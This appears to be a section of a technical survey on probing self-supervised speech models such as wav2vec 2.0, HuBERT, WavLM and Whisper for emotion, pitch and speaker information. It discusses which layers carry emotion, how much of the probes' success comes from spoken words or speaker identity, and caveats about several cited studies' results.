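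The RAVDESS score is the more informative of the two. The sentences are fixed, so the words can't help the probe, and the split keeps it from learning how a test speaker sounds when angry. The probe still labels about 1,017 of the 1,440 clips correctly (70.6 percent) from layer 5, against about 761 from the last layer. If Li and colleagues picked the best layer using the same test scores they report, the 70.6 percent is slightly too high. But a plain average of all the layers, which requires no choice of layer, got 67.3 percent, and a learned mixture got 68.5.

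### Why accuracy peaks in the middle

At layer 0, each vector covers 25 milliseconds of sound. It can encode how loud or high the voice is at that moment, but not whether the pitch is rising. The transformer layers add the surrounding context, and several in sequence can build up a description of pitch movement and rhythm, which presumably explains the climb.

Li and colleagues explain the fall with an earlier analysis by Ankita Pasad and colleagues. In the middle layers of wav2vec 2.0, the vectors represent speech sounds well and have lost little of the original acoustic detail. Higher layers increasingly represent which word the speaker said and what it means. Another reason the last layers lose emotion is that pretraining applies its loss to the final output, which has to match the codebook entry for one hidden frame but doesn't have to describe the rest of the clip.

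This account also explains why the two corpora behave differently. The deeper layers lose acoustic detail but represent the words better. In IEMOCAP the words often hint at the emotion, so the gain roughly makes up for the loss, and accuracy barely changes from the middle layers until layer 11. In RAVDESS, knowing that the sentence was "Kids are talking by the door" gives no clue to the emotion, so nothing offsets the loss and accuracy drops almost 18 points from the best layer to the last.

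The account fits less well after the longer fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on 960 hours of transcribed speech should represent words best, yet its last layer scores almost eight points lower on IEMOCAP than the pretrained model's. Li and colleagues suggest that the layer relies too much on imperfect recognition of the words. The last layer may also now serve mainly to predict a letter for each frame, so that averaging over the clip leaves something like letter counts. But the model with 100 hours of fine-tuning predicts letters too, and its last layer does slightly better than the pretrained one, so neither explanation is complete. The drop is confined to the upper layers, and the best layer scores about the same before and after fine-tuning.

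### The similarity test that pointed the other way

Li and colleagues also measured which acoustic properties each layer keeps, and their conclusion seems to contradict their own probes. They computed four groups of measurements for each short frame: energy (such as loudness), frequency (pitch and vocal tract resonances), spectral balance, and voice quality. Voice quality here means jitter and shimmer, which are small irregularities in the timing and strength of successive vocal fold vibrations. For comparison, they added MFCCs, the compact spectral description used in HuBERT's first round of training, to represent the speech sounds.

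They compared these measurements with each layer by canonical correlation analysis, or CCA. Let *X* be a table with one row per frame and 768 columns, holding the layer's vectors, and let *Y* be a table with the same rows, holding the acoustic measurements. CCA looks for a weighted sum of the columns of *X* and a weighted sum of the columns of *Y* that correlate as strongly as possible:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,\,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xa,\ Yb)$$

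CCA then finds a second pair of weighted sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. The similarity between the two tables is a summary of the resulting correlations. If *Y* has a single column, say pitch, then ρ₁ is the correlation between the measured pitch and the best linear estimate of it from the layer. So CCA against a handful of features is close to a linear probe for those features.

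The similarity to the paralinguistic measurements changed less across layers than the similarity to MFCCs. Jitter and shimmer seemed to be almost absent from the representation. In the fine-tuned models, the similarities kept falling with depth. Li and colleagues concluded from this that wav2vec 2.0 "lacks the ability to capture paralinguistic information". The 2026 thesis claims only that the representations lack "certain" paralinguistic information.

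The milder version fits better with the 70.6 percent on RAVDESS. A layer can lose jitter and shimmer and still keep pitch and loudness, which Major and Chatterjee found to vary with emotion in those recordings. Jitter is also hard to measure in a 25-millisecond frame, because a voice at 100 hertz completes only two or three vibrations in that time. Part of the mismatch may therefore be noise in *Y*.

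The probes and the CCA also work at different time scales. CCA tests whether the layer follows a measurement from frame to frame, while the probe uses one vector for the whole clip. Even if each frame gives only a rough reading of vocal effort, the average of 150 frames can be accurate. If the errors were independent, the average would be about 12 times as accurate as a single frame (the square root of 150), but neighbouring frames are far from independent. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that the similarity rose when they averaged the frames over stretches about as long as a speech sound, and rose again with stretches about as long as a word. Some of that rise may be an artefact, because averaging leaves fewer rows, and CCA finds spuriously high correlations more easily when rows are few.

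The inference from the flat curves is also weak. A flat curve means that the similarity stays about the same through the network, which would also happen if the model preserved pitch and loudness from the first layer to the last.

Computing CCA separately for each emotion can also miss differences between emotions, because correlation ignores constant offsets. Li and colleagues used this method and found the highest similarity for neutral speech, with the curves for the different emotions close together in the upper layers of the pretrained model. They took this as a sign that masked prediction does not help to distinguish emotions. But if every angry vector differed from every calm vector by the same fixed amount, a probe could separate the two perfectly, while a CCA within the angry clips would not detect the difference.

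*Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied Whisper, a speech recogniser that learned from transcripts and so is not self-supervised. The experiment used Expresso, a dataset in which the same speakers say the same sentences in several styles, such as happy, sad, whispered and laughing. For pairs of styles, the researchers compared the two sets of vectors using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which subtracts the averages first and gives a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning greater similarity. The score stayed between 0.92 and 1.00 through all 32 layers and ended at about 0.99. Yet a linear probe for seven styles, tested each time on a speaker left out of training, rose from about 51 percent accuracy at layer 0 to about 83 percent at the last layer, where chance is 14.3 percent. Koduru and colleagues conclude that a high similarity score does not show that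 information is absent.

The CCA result still supports a narrower claim than the original, that individual frames of wav2vec 2.0 do not closely follow jitter and shimmer. It is not evidence that emotion is missing from the representations.

### Reading pitch and loudness frame by frame

Lin and colleagues tested for prosody more directly in their 2022 SUPERB-prosody benchmark. Using LibriTTS, a set of audiobook readings by many speakers, they trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of either pitch or energy (roughly, loudness) in each frame. Each probe's input was a learned mixture of one model's layers. They used the program pYAAPT to compute the pitch targets and didn't count frames without a measurable pitch, such as those in an "s" sound.

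Of the 15 models, 14 predicted pitch better than filterbank features did. The exception was vq-wav2vec, an early relative of wav2vec 2.0. All 15 beat filterbanks on energy. WavLM was the best on pitch, and several models came closer to the target than REAPER, a program built to track pitch. The comparison with REAPER favours the probes, though, because the target is the output of another pitch tracker, pYAAPT, including its mistakes, and only the probes were trained on that output. It still shows that a linear probe on these features can match pYAAPT about as closely as another good pitch tracker does.

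LibriTTS consists of audiobooks, which the models were also trained on, so Lin and colleagues repeated the test in Mandarin and Polish with models trained only on English. In Mandarin, the mean squared error for log pitch was 0.050 with filterbanks, 0.012 with wav2vec 2.0 Base and 0.008 with WavLM Base. If these are natural logarithms, the typical error falls from about 25 percent of the pitch with filterbanks to about 9 percent with WavLM Base. In Polish, the mean squared error was 0.096 with filterbanks and 0.019 with WavLM Base.

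In a harder version of the test, the probe had to predict pitch and energy 0.12 to 1 second ahead, while the model received only the audio up to the present. HuBERT Large had the lowest pitch error at every distance. Its error grew only from 0.025 to 0.037 over that range, whereas the error of a small recurrent network on filterbanks grew from 0.049 to 0.157. Nobody can predict the melody of a sentence that precisely a second ahead, so the features probably describe the speaker's usual pitch, which is a good guess at any distance. If so, a good score on pitch reconstruction depends partly on recognising what kind of voice is speaking. Energy rises and falls with every syllable, and HuBERT Large's error on it more than tripled over the same range.

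So the representations contain pitch and loudness in a form that a linear probe can use. This is hard to reconcile with the broad claim that wav2vec 2.0 discards paralinguistic information, but it is compatible with a loss of voice quality, which Lin and colleagues did not test. They also found that for most models the first few layers contributed most to pitch and energy. Emotion peaks later, presumably because a probe for emotion needs context as well as the raw pitch value. A high pitch at the end of a question means something different from a high pitch in the middle of a shouted word, and the middle layers have more of that context.

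### Larger and multilingual models

wav2vec 2.0 Base is small and old by now, and it learned from English only. The most careful recent layer-by-layer study is by Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026), in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*. They used Emozionalmente, an Italian corpus of 6,902 clips for which 431 people acted out seven emotions, with 986 clips for each. The training, validation and test sets have no speakers in common. They froze HuBERT Large, WavLM Large and XLS-R 300M, a multilingual model trained in the same way as wav2vec 2.0, and probed ten depths between layer 0 and layer 24.

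Among probes that read a single layer, XLS-R did best, with an unweighted average recall of 82.5 percent at layer 13, compared with 14.3 percent for guessing. HuBERT Large reached 80.8 percent, also at layer 13, and WavLM Large reached 80.7 percent at layer 18. Giordano and colleagues point out that they chose these layers by their test scores, which biases the results upward. Probes that learned a mixture of all layers avoid that choice, and they scored 80.1 percent for XLS-R, 79.6 for HuBERT Large and 82.2 for WavLM Large. The three models therefore perform similarly, and which one scores highest depends on whether the probe reads one layer or all of them.

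The corpus also includes listeners' judgements, which can be compared with the probe's scores. Five people labelled each clip without knowing which emotion the speaker meant to express. A single listener matched the intended emotion 66.4 percent of the time, and the most common answer among the five matched it 79.1 percent of the time. A probe on frozen features recovers the intended emotion about as often as the listeners' most common answer. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it trained on 4,142 labelled clips from the same corpus and could learn how people act emotions when a researcher asks them to.

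When Giordano and colleagues trained and tested on the listeners' most common answer, the best score fell to 74.6 percent. Much of the difference comes from clips on which people disagree. Accuracy was 92.3 percent on test clips where all five listeners gave the same answer and 48.4 percent where the vote was tied. Like the listeners, the probes most often confused joy with surprise, fear with sadness and disgust with sadness. This is decent evidence that the probes pick up much the same cues in the voice as listeners do, although these confusions would also occur if those pairs sound alike in every respect.

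Emotion is harder to read from television dialogue. In *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition*, Combei (2025) trained a probe with three hidden layers on every layer of two multilingual models, using MELD, a corpus of dialogue from *Friends*. Scores are weighted F1, which averages the F1 of the seven emotions in proportion to how common they are. On the development set, which Combei used to choose the layer, XLS-R 2B, which has 48 transformer layers, scored 38.9 at layer 0, peaked at 48.9 at layer 26 and fell to 42.4 at the last layer. w2v-BERT 2.0 peaked at 48.0 at layer 14 of 24 and then fell to 38.3. On the test set, layer 26 of XLS-R 2B scored 49.3, slightly above the best earlier system that used only audio (48.9) but below a language model that used automatic transcripts (51.5). The main cast presumably appears in both the training and the test data,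 so familiar voices may have raised the 49.3.

| Study and model | Speech | Best layer | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, wav2vec 2.0 Base | IEMOCAP | 6 of 12 | 65.2 (accuracy) |
| Li and colleagues, wav2vec 2.0 Base | RAVDESS | 5 of 12 | 70.6 (accuracy) |
| Giordano and colleagues, HuBERT Large | Emozionalmente | 13 of 24 | 80.8 (average recall) |
| Giordano and colleagues, XLS-R 300M | Emozionalmente | 13 of 24 | 82.5 (average recall) |
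| Giordano and colleagues, WavLM Large | Emozionalmente | 18 of 24 | 80.7 (average recall) |
| Combei, w2v-BERT 2.0 | MELD | 14 of 24 | 48.0 (weighted F1) |
| Combei, XLS-R 2B | MELD | 26 of 48 | 48.9 (weighted F1) |

The depths in the table are comparable, but the scores in the last column aren't. Six of the seven peaks lie between 40 and 60 percent of the way up, in networks of 12, 24 and 48 layers. The exact layer number means little, because the peaks are broad. In XLS-R 2B, layers 24 to 36 all score within 1.4 points of each other, and in w2v-BERT 2.0, layer 6 scores about a tenth of a point below layer 14. Giordano and colleagues also show again that the weights of a learned mixture are a poor guide to the best layer. For XLS-R, the largest weight was near layer 18, but the best single layer was 13.

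Zaiem and colleagues' linear probes on IEMOCAP don't fit this pattern. They relied on the last layer of HuBERT and WavLM, perhaps because they were detecting emotion from the words. Chiu and colleagues found another unexpected pattern across layers, in which larger models recover information about the speaker in their deep layers.

### When the last layer fails, and when it is the best

Many engineers use the last layer by default, which can give very poor results with self-supervised models. In *Using Large Speech Models for Feature Extraction in Cross-Lingual Speech Emotion Recognition*, D'Asaro, Márquez Villacís and colleagues (2024) compared a linear probe on the last layer with a larger probe on a learned mixture of all layers. They used nine corpora in eight languages, including Greek, Persian and Egyptian Arabic, and kept the test speakers out of training. They averaged F1 scores over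 the emotions and then over the corpora.

| Model | Last layer only | Mixture of all layers |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 47.9 | 53.4 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 12.1 | 57.5 |
| XLS-R | 5.4 | 40.9 |
| Whisper Small | 60.9 | 45.1 |
| Whisper Medium | 60.7 | 38.0 |

wav2vec 2.0 Large still scored just 12.9 when the probe had hidden layers but used only features from the model's last layer, so the larger probe doesn't explain the difference for the wav2vec family.

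The probe on XLS-R's last layer scored 5.4. The corpora have between four and seven emotions, and a classifier that gave every clip the same answer would average about 5.3 across them if the emotions were equally common, so the probe learned practically nothing. The low score seems more likely to come from the training settings than from a lack of emotional information in the layer, since Combei's probe on the last layer of XLS-R 2B lost only 6.5 points from the peak. D'Asaro and colleagues trained every probe with the same settings, which may not have suited the values these layers output.

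D'Asaro and colleagues also found that the English-only versions of wav2vec 2.0 usually beat the multilingual XLS-R in other languages. On DEMoS, an Italian corpus, wav2vec 2.0 Large scored 88.3 and XLS-R 67.7. Giordano and colleagues, however, found XLS-R slightly ahead of two English models on Italian speech. The choice of layers may again explain the difference, since XLS-R did better in their tests with a single middle layer than with a mixture, and D'Asaro and colleagues compared only mixtures. The scores for single languages are also rough, because several of the nine corpora have just five or six speakers, so a test set of a tenth of the clips contains one voice at most. The benefit of pretraining is clearer. In Egyptian Arabic, a transformer that D'Asaro and colleagues trained from scratch scored 33.2, against 53.4 for wav2vec 2.0 Large.

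By contrast, Whisper's last layer works best, in line with the steady rise that Koduru and colleagues saw. This may be because Whisper's encoder passes its last layer to a separate decoder that writes the text, so that layer doesn't have to match a narrow target itself. D'Asaro and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the kind of pretraining, but they leave the question open. However, *Layer-Wise Probing of Paralinguistic Attributes in Fine-Tuned Whisper for Kazakh Speech* (Aldabergen, Kynabay and Kadyrov, 2026) found emotion mainly in the middle layers of a version of Whisper adapted to Kazakh. How well a simple probe can read emotion from Whisper also varies with the data. In *Is Text All You Need?* (2026), logistic regression on averaged Whisper states reached 57.6 percent for new speakers, where the most common emotion made up 23.7 percent of the recordings.

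### Laughs, sobs and screams

Self-supervised models do much worse on sounds without words, where there is no transcript to draw on. Márquez Villacís, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Adaptability of Large Speech Models to Non-Verbal Vocalization Task*, trained linear probes on a mixture of layers from several frozen models. One of their datasets, VIVAE, has 1,085 wordless vocalisations by 11 people expressing six emotions. Probes identified the emotion correctly 35.0 percent of the time with HuBERT Base, 30.1 percent with wav2vec 2.0 Base and 20.9 percent with WavLM Base+, where chance is 16.7 percent. Whisper Base did a little better, at 38.0 percent. They split each dataset randomly into 80, 10 and 10 percent and don't mention keeping speakers apart. If the same people appeared in training and test, that would have raised the scores.

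Pretraining still helps with such sounds when labelled data is scarce. *Foundation Model Embeddings Meet Blended Emotions* (2026) describes an entry to a competition on recordings of actors laughing, crying, gasping and growling. A probe on frozen wav2vec 2.0 features, averaged over layers 6 to 12, scored 0.207 on the competition's measure. Fine-tuning all 95 million weights on the 2,456 training clips gave 0.161 because the model overfitted.

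The weak results on VIVAE suggest that emotion can be read from these models mostly when it modifies ordinary speech. Their training tasks reward whatever helps to identify speech sounds, and sobs contain no speech sounds. The scores of 70 to 80 percent on acted sentences therefore may not carry over to the strongest expressions of emotion, which are often wordless.

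## How much of an emotion probe's success comes from the words?

Suppose a customer tells a shop, "This is the third parcel you've lost, and I want my money back." Her words alone make anger a good guess. If a probe can decode some of those words from HuBERT's features, it can predict anger without using anything about her voice. This can happen throughout a corpus of free speech, because angry people tend to say angry things. The words are then a confound, a property correlated with the label.

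The features carry words in a usable form. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 hold substantial information about which word someone is saying within that word's own frames, according to *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026). In *SpeechGLUE*, Ashihara, Moriya and colleagues (2023) tested for sentiment, which is closer to emotion. They ran written sentences labelled positive or negative through a speech synthesiser with a single voice, then trained a small probe on a mixture of each frozen model's layers. The voice carried no deliberate emotion, so only the words could reveal the label. On 872 sentences, where always guessing the more common label scores 50.9 percent, a network with random weights reached 55.0 percent and filterbank features 64.6. wav2vec 2.0 Base barely beat filterbanks, at 65.8, but wav2vec 2.0 Large reached 73.3, HuBERT Large 81.0 and WavLM Large 82.7.

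In real speech, tone also varies with the words. *Opinionated, Hesitant and Stressed* (Porupski and Ljubešić, 2026) compared the two in over a million utterances from the Croatian, Czech, Polish and Serbian parliaments. A language model scored the sentiment of each transcript, and software measured pitch, loudness and speaking rate. In all four parliaments, politicians spoke higher, louder and faster when their words were negative, with a partial rise again for the most positive words. The differences were nearly always statistically significant, though with a million utterances even a tiny difference would be. In data like these, a probe that detects either the loudness or the sentiment of the words will also predict the other. A later section describes mathematical methods for removing words from features, and these can remove some of the tone too.

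### Fixed sentences and unseen sentences

The simplest control is to have every speaker say the same sentences in every emotion, so that the words give a probe no clue to the emotion. RAVDESS does this, and CREMA-D does it on a larger scale, with 91 actors, twelve sentences and six emotions. EMO-DB, an older German corpus, uses ten sentences.

When a dataset uses fixed sentences, the same few appear in both training and test, so a probe can learn how a particular sentence sounds when people say it sadly. *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (2026), a study of political speech, points out that EMO-DB's actors consistently pause longer in sad versions and speak angry ones staccato, and argues that a model can exploit rhythms specific to these texts. Pauses are part of the delivery, so I wouldn't count this as reading the words, but the probe's score may not hold for new sentences.

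One remedy is to test the probe on words that never occur in training. *AudioFM* (2026), which presents a general audio model, does this with TESS, a corpus in which two speakers say 200 words in seven emotions. The probe trains on 160 of the words and is tested on the other 40. Both speakers appear in both training and test, so familiar voices can still help the probe.

Testing on unseen sentences matters far more when each sentence belongs to only one emotion, as in JTES, a Japanese corpus in which 100 people each read 200 sentences taken from Twitter, 50 per emotion. In *Effect of different splitting criteria on the performance of speech emotion recognition*, Atmaja and Sasou (2022) trained a network on 14,400 clips and tested it on 400, changing only what the training and test sets had in common.

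| Test clips contain | Accuracy on four emotions (%) |
|---|---|
| Familiar speakers, familiar sentences | 89.4 |
| New speakers, familiar sentences | 86.6 |
| New speakers, new sentences | 70.7 |
| Familiar speakers, new sentences | 62.4 |

The drop from 86.6 to 70.7 is the most useful comparison, because the speakers are new in both cases. The 62.4 for new sentences from familiar speakers is odd, since these should be easier than new sentences from strangers, which scored 70.7. The small test set may explain it. Every sentence has 100 clips, and Atmaja and Sasou's original division put all but 400 of the 20,000 clips into training, so this test set can contain only four sentences. A few unusual ones would be enough to lower the score. The 86.6 likewise comes from just two speakers, so the size of the drop is a rough estimate.

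The network's input was 6,552 hand-crafted acoustic measurements per clip, many of them summaries of the sound spectrum, with no transcript or self-supervised features. These measurements seem to be enough for the network to recognise a sentence that many other speakers read in the training data. Self-supervised features represent words much better, so the same design would probably make the results of a HuBERT probe at least as misleading.

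IEMOCAP has a milder version of the problem. Its five pairs of actors performed some of the same scripts, so a split that separates the speakers still leaves very similar dialogue in training and test. Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2024), in *Fusion approaches for emotion recognition from speech using acoustic and text-based features*, trained one classifier on transcripts and another on hand-crafted acoustic features, and compared three ways of splitting the corpus. Once they had separated the speakers, separating the scripts as well made little difference to the acoustic classifier. The transcript classifier's scores were much too high until they separated both. Earlier studies had found that text performed clearly better than audio on IEMOCAP. With speakers and scripts both separated, the two were about equal, at 55.2 percent average recall for text and 56.0 for audio.

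A probe on self-supervised features presumably falls somewhere between those two classifiers. Holding out one speaker at a time, as Zaiem and colleagues did when comparing nine models, doesn't by itself remove the repeated lines, so these scores may be somewhat too high. Some researchers avoid the issue by dropping the scripted half of the corpus. *Learning Discriminative features using Center Loss and Reconstruction as Regularizer* (2019) does so on the grounds that the scripted text correlates strongly with the labels. The remaining corpus is smaller and less balanced, with neutral speech making up 48.8 percent.

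*Extending RNN-T-based speech recognition systems with emotion and language classification* (2022) provides some contrary evidence. It describes a speech recogniser that also outputs an emotion. The system's accuracy on IEMOCAP differed only slightly between the scripted and improvised sessions, and the paper concludes that the model learns from the sound and not just from the text. This is good evidence that memorised scripts weren't driving the system's score, but the words could still have contributed, because improvised lines can match the emotion too.

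### What a transcript alone can do

On MSP-Podcast, a dataset of unscripted speech, Pepino and colleagues classified four emotions in speakers who were not in the training set. They got an average recall of 51.0 percent from automatic transcripts, 45.7 percent from acoustic features, and up to 59.1 percent from the two combined. On IEMOCAP, the combination reached 65.1 percent. Since the combination beats either source alone by at least eight points, the sound and the words must each contain information the other lacks. Pepino and colleagues trained every system with ten random seeds and warn that the ranking of systems often changed between seeds, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

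Their acoustic features were hand-crafted, but Combei found that automatic transcripts outscored even a self-supervised speech model on MELD, with 51.5 against 49.3 for XLS-R 2B. Combei used the same small classifier for both and kept all the pretrained models frozen. Whisper transcribed each clip, and the language model DeBERTa represented the transcript.

With the manual transcripts that come with MELD, the text score rose to 60.9. Combei gives this figure when discussing the development set, so the better comparison is probably the 51.7 that automatic transcripts scored there. Recognition errors may explain only part of this roughly nine-point gap, because manual transcripts can include exclamation marks, which reflect delivery. Automatic transcripts can reflect delivery too. In *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration*, Yuanchao Li reports that recognition errors on emotional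 speech follow systematic patterns linked to word types and emotions. A classifier could therefore learn to associate garbled text with shouting.

The speech probe could have been using the words, but scores of 51.5 and 49.3 don't prove it, because two classifiers can get similar scores by being right about different clips.

### Podcasts re-spoken in a neutral voice

Researchers can test whether a speech model uses the words by keeping the words and replacing the voice. Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Dawn of the transformer era in speech emotion recognition*, did this with seven versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. They fine-tuned each one on MSP-Podcast to predict arousal, valence and dominance. They used Google's speech synthesiser to read out the manual transcripts, which covered 55 percent of the test clips. The models that predicted valence best on the real clips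 also did best on the synthetic ones. When they froze the transformer layers and trained only the output layers, the valence score on synthetic speech fell to almost zero.

Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, repeated the test with freely available tools on the best of these models, a wav2vec 2.0 Large pretrained on 63,000 hours of audio, including telephone calls. They compared a fine-tuned version, whose transformer layers were trained further on the podcast ratings, with a frozen version, in which only the output layer was trained. The frozen version is therefore a probe on the model's last layer, averaged over the clip.

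They ran a speech recogniser over every clip and passed the transcripts to a synthesiser built from the LJ Speech recordings. The synthetic voice has some natural rise and fall from sentence structure, but nobody trained it to express emotion. They then compared both models' predictions for the synthetic clips with people's ratings of the original recordings. The scores are the concordance correlation coefficients (CCC) printed in the paper.

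| Speech | Model | Arousal | Valence | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original podcasts | Fine-tuned | .745 | .634 | .635 |
| Original podcasts | Frozen | .696 | .592 | .400 |
| Neutral synthetic voice | Fine-tuned | .041 | .386 | .048 |
| Neutral synthetic voice | Frozen | .014 | .015 | .024 |

The valence and dominance figures for the original podcasts seem to be swapped. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues took those two rows from the earlier study by Wagner and colleagues, which gives the fine-tuned model .634 for dominance and .635 for valence. The swap makes little difference for that model, but it matters for the frozen one. As printed, fine-tuning adds .042 to valence and .235 to dominance, but Wagner and colleagues say that valence in particular needed fine-tuning. The frozen model's valence score on real speech was therefore probably .400, not .592. In either case, it fell to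 .015.

The fine-tuned model kept well over half of its valence score when it had only the words. That score, .386, is close to the .377 an earlier system achieved on the real recordings. The arousal and dominance scores fell almost to zero, so the model's predictions of how excited or forceful someone sounds must have come almost entirely from the voice.

We can't conclude that words account for .386 of the .635 CCC, because a model that hears both words and tone may get the same information from each. The synthetic test probably also understates the role of the words. The recogniser got about one word in three wrong (a word error rate of 34.7 percent), so the synthetic voice often read out something the speaker never said.

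### Does the fine-tuned model understand the sentence?

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues then gave the same synthesiser sentences from CheckList, a toolkit that fills templates with chosen words to test text classifiers. The sentences are about air travel, such as "That was a wonderful aircraft." When words stood alone, the fine-tuned model's average valence scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were .412 for negative words, .509 for neutral words and .588 for positive words. Inside a sentence, the averages were further apart, at .395, .565 and .692. Words like "really" and "somewhat" had little effect, and no manipulation had a large effect on arousal or dominance.

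The model seems to have learned to treat "not" as a mildly bad sign wherever it occurs. Negating positive sentences lowered the average predicted valence from .692 to .509, as it should. But negating negative sentences, which should have raised the average, lowered it slightly from .395 to .372, and negating neutral sentences lowered it from .565 to .450. Only the neutral drop was statistically significant, so the evidence for the other two is weak. A plausible cause is that clips with more negations have slightly lower valence ratings in the training data (a correlation of −.142).

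A third experiment supports this. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trained probes on every transformer layer to predict twelve linguistic and eight acoustic properties, including the number of negations in a clip. Fine-tuning left most of these about as easy to predict as before, but the error for negations fell by about 70 percent, by far the largest improvement. So the fine-tuned model responds to words, but often more to single words than to the meaning of the sentence.

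### Reading the frozen model's collapse

The frozen model matters most for probing. The probe's score collapsed when only the words remained, which suggests that it wasn't relying on them much, though something else about the test could have caused the collapse.

The synthetic clips differ from podcasts in much more than emotion, since they have one voice, no background noise and no music, and the output layer was not trained on anything like them. The low CCC could also come from too narrow a range of predictions. If the frozen model's predictions correlated at .3 with the ratings but spread only a tenth as widely, the CCC would be about .06 even with the right average. So the model could respond weakly to the words and still score .015. The CheckList sentences hint at such a response, with predictions of .526 for isolated negative words and .602 for neutral ones, but this difference wasn't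 significant.

The transcription errors are a less likely cause, because Wagner and colleagues used manual transcripts and a different synthesiser, and their frozen models also scored close to zero. Random variation in training is also unlikely. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trained each version only once, which would be a serious weakness if the two scores were close, but a gap between .386 and .015 is hard to produce by chance. Wagner and colleagues also saw the same pattern across several models.

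The collapse therefore suggests only that a simple output layer on the averaged last layer, trained on real podcasts, doesn't respond to the words in a way that carries over to a neutral synthetic voice. It doesn't show that the frozen features lack the words. Ashihara and colleagues read sentiment from frozen wav2vec 2.0 Large with 73.3 percent accuracy, using a synthetic voice that came from the same LJ Speech recordings. Their probe had the advantages of access to every layer, a hidden layer of its own, and training on 67,347 neutrally spoken sentences in which the words were the only clue. A probe trained on real podcasts can also use loudness and pitch, and it may rely on whichever cues are easiest to use.

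Some of the frozen model's .400 on real podcasts could also come from the speaker's identity, the microphone or the room, which resynthesis removes along with the emotional tone. A more informative version of the experiment would include a synthetic voice that speaks the same transcripts with emotion. If the frozen model's arousal score recovered, that would show that the model can handle synthetic speech and that its near-zero score on neutral speech reflects the missing tone. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues suggest a similar experiment, using emotional voice conversion, as future work.

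### Why valence depends on the words more than arousal does

Arousal changes the voice in ways that are easy to measure, because excited people tend to speak louder, faster and higher. Valence doesn't change the voice in such a simple way. Joy and anger have opposite valence, but both can be loud and lively. In RAVDESS, Major and Chatterjee found that happy and angry sentences both varied more in pitch than calm or sad ones. A listener who hears raised voices through a wall may know that people are excited but not whether it's a party or a fight, which a few words would make clear.

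Lahtinen, Mustanoja and Räsänen (2026), in *Looking for Affect in Spontaneous Finnish Speech through Linguistic Interpretability*, trained small networks to predict listeners' ratings from features of the transcript, features of the sound, or both. On 2,000 test clips from speakers who didn't appear in training, sound predicted arousal much better than text did (a CCC of .686 against .196), but text predicted valence slightly better (.266 against .213). The main acoustic features came from ExHuBERT, an emotion model that had seen no Finnish in its emotion training. The researchers left it unchanged so that it would respond to sound and not to Finnish words.

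They also found that a network given only the listeners' arousal rating for each clip predicted valence with a CCC of .239, about as well as all the acoustic features together (.213). This suggests that the acoustic features may predict valence mainly through arousal, though the experiment doesn't test this directly.

In larger systems tested on English podcasts, adding text also mainly helps valence. For a 2025 competition on MSP-Podcast, *MATER* (Jon, Jin and colleagues, 2025) added the text model T5 to a fine-tuned WavLM. On the development set, valence rose from .735 to .764, while arousal went from .693 to .695 and dominance from .625 to .629. Wagner and colleagues had found that adding text features to their fine-tuned models helped valence in some cases and made arousal and dominance slightly worse. Their two multilingual models gained most on valence. Their best model gained nothing,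 presumably because it had already learned to use the English words during fine-tuning.

Still, the voice carries some information about valence. Actors in RAVDESS say the same sentence happily and angrily, and a probe on wav2vec 2.0 can usually identify the intended emotion. In the Slavic parliaments, negative wording is also consistently linked to a higher, louder voice. But that link probably depends on the setting. Negative speech in a parliament is often an attack on an opponent, whereas in a podcast about bereavement it may be slow and quiet. A probe that learned from parliamentary recordings that loud speech is negative would get the podcast wrong, while the word "terrible" suggests negativity in both.

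This also affects how to read scores on emotion categories. A probe can tell anger from sadness by the voice because they differ largely in arousal. Anger and happiness differ in valence, which in free speech is often easier to detect from the words. A probe with good overall accuracy on IEMOCAP might therefore be using the voice for one distinction and the words for the other. A simple test would be to compare how often it confuses anger with happiness on free speech and on fixed sentences.

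## Do the models encode speaker traits, and do these inflate emotion scores?

When the same sentences are spoken in every emotion, a probe can't guess the emotion from the words, but the features still describe the speaker's voice and the recording conditions. If certain speakers or microphones in a corpus go with certain emotions, a probe can get a high emotion score from the voice or recording conditions alone.

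### Speaker, gender, pitch and tempo

Chiu and colleagues probed each layer of 11 frozen models for six properties, using a 500-unit probe. The models were versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and the related UniSpeech-SAT. The speech came from a corpus of 236,220 English clips with about 1,300 speakers, which Ji, Zuo and colleagues (2023) assembled from existing collections in *TextrolSpeech* to train speech synthesisers. Software rated each clip's pitch, tempo and energy as high, normal or low. For comparison, Chiu and colleagues also probed five speaker-verification networks, which were trained only to tell speakers apart.

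The table gives test accuracies in percent from the 2026 revision of the study, with the best layers in brackets. The 2025 version had slightly different scores.

| Property | Six models with 12 layers | Five models with 24 or 48 layers | Speaker-verification networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 76.0–87.0 (0–9) | 95.0–100 (3–7) | 98.0–99.0 |
| Gender | 99.0–100 (3–7) | 99.5–100 (2–18) | 99.5–100 |
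| Pitch level | 94.0–95.0 (0–1) | 93.5–96.0 (0–1) | 79.0–86.5 |
| Tempo level | 84.5–87.5 (9–11) | 86.0–89.5 (15–48) | 67.5–71.5 |
| Energy level | 68.5–75.0 (1–11) | 71.0–77.0 (2–12) | 63.5–67.0 |
| Emotion | 89.0–91.0 (5–11) | 93.5–95.5 (9–18) | 84.5–93.0 |

Pitch is easiest to decode from the lowest layers, where each vector describes a short slice of sound. Tempo scores peak in much later layers, presumably because a model has to represent speech sounds before it can represent their rate. The energy scores are surprisingly low, given that Lin and colleagues could predict energy frame by frame from similar models. The models may encode how loudness changes within a clip but little of its overall level, since some of them rescale the incoming sound.

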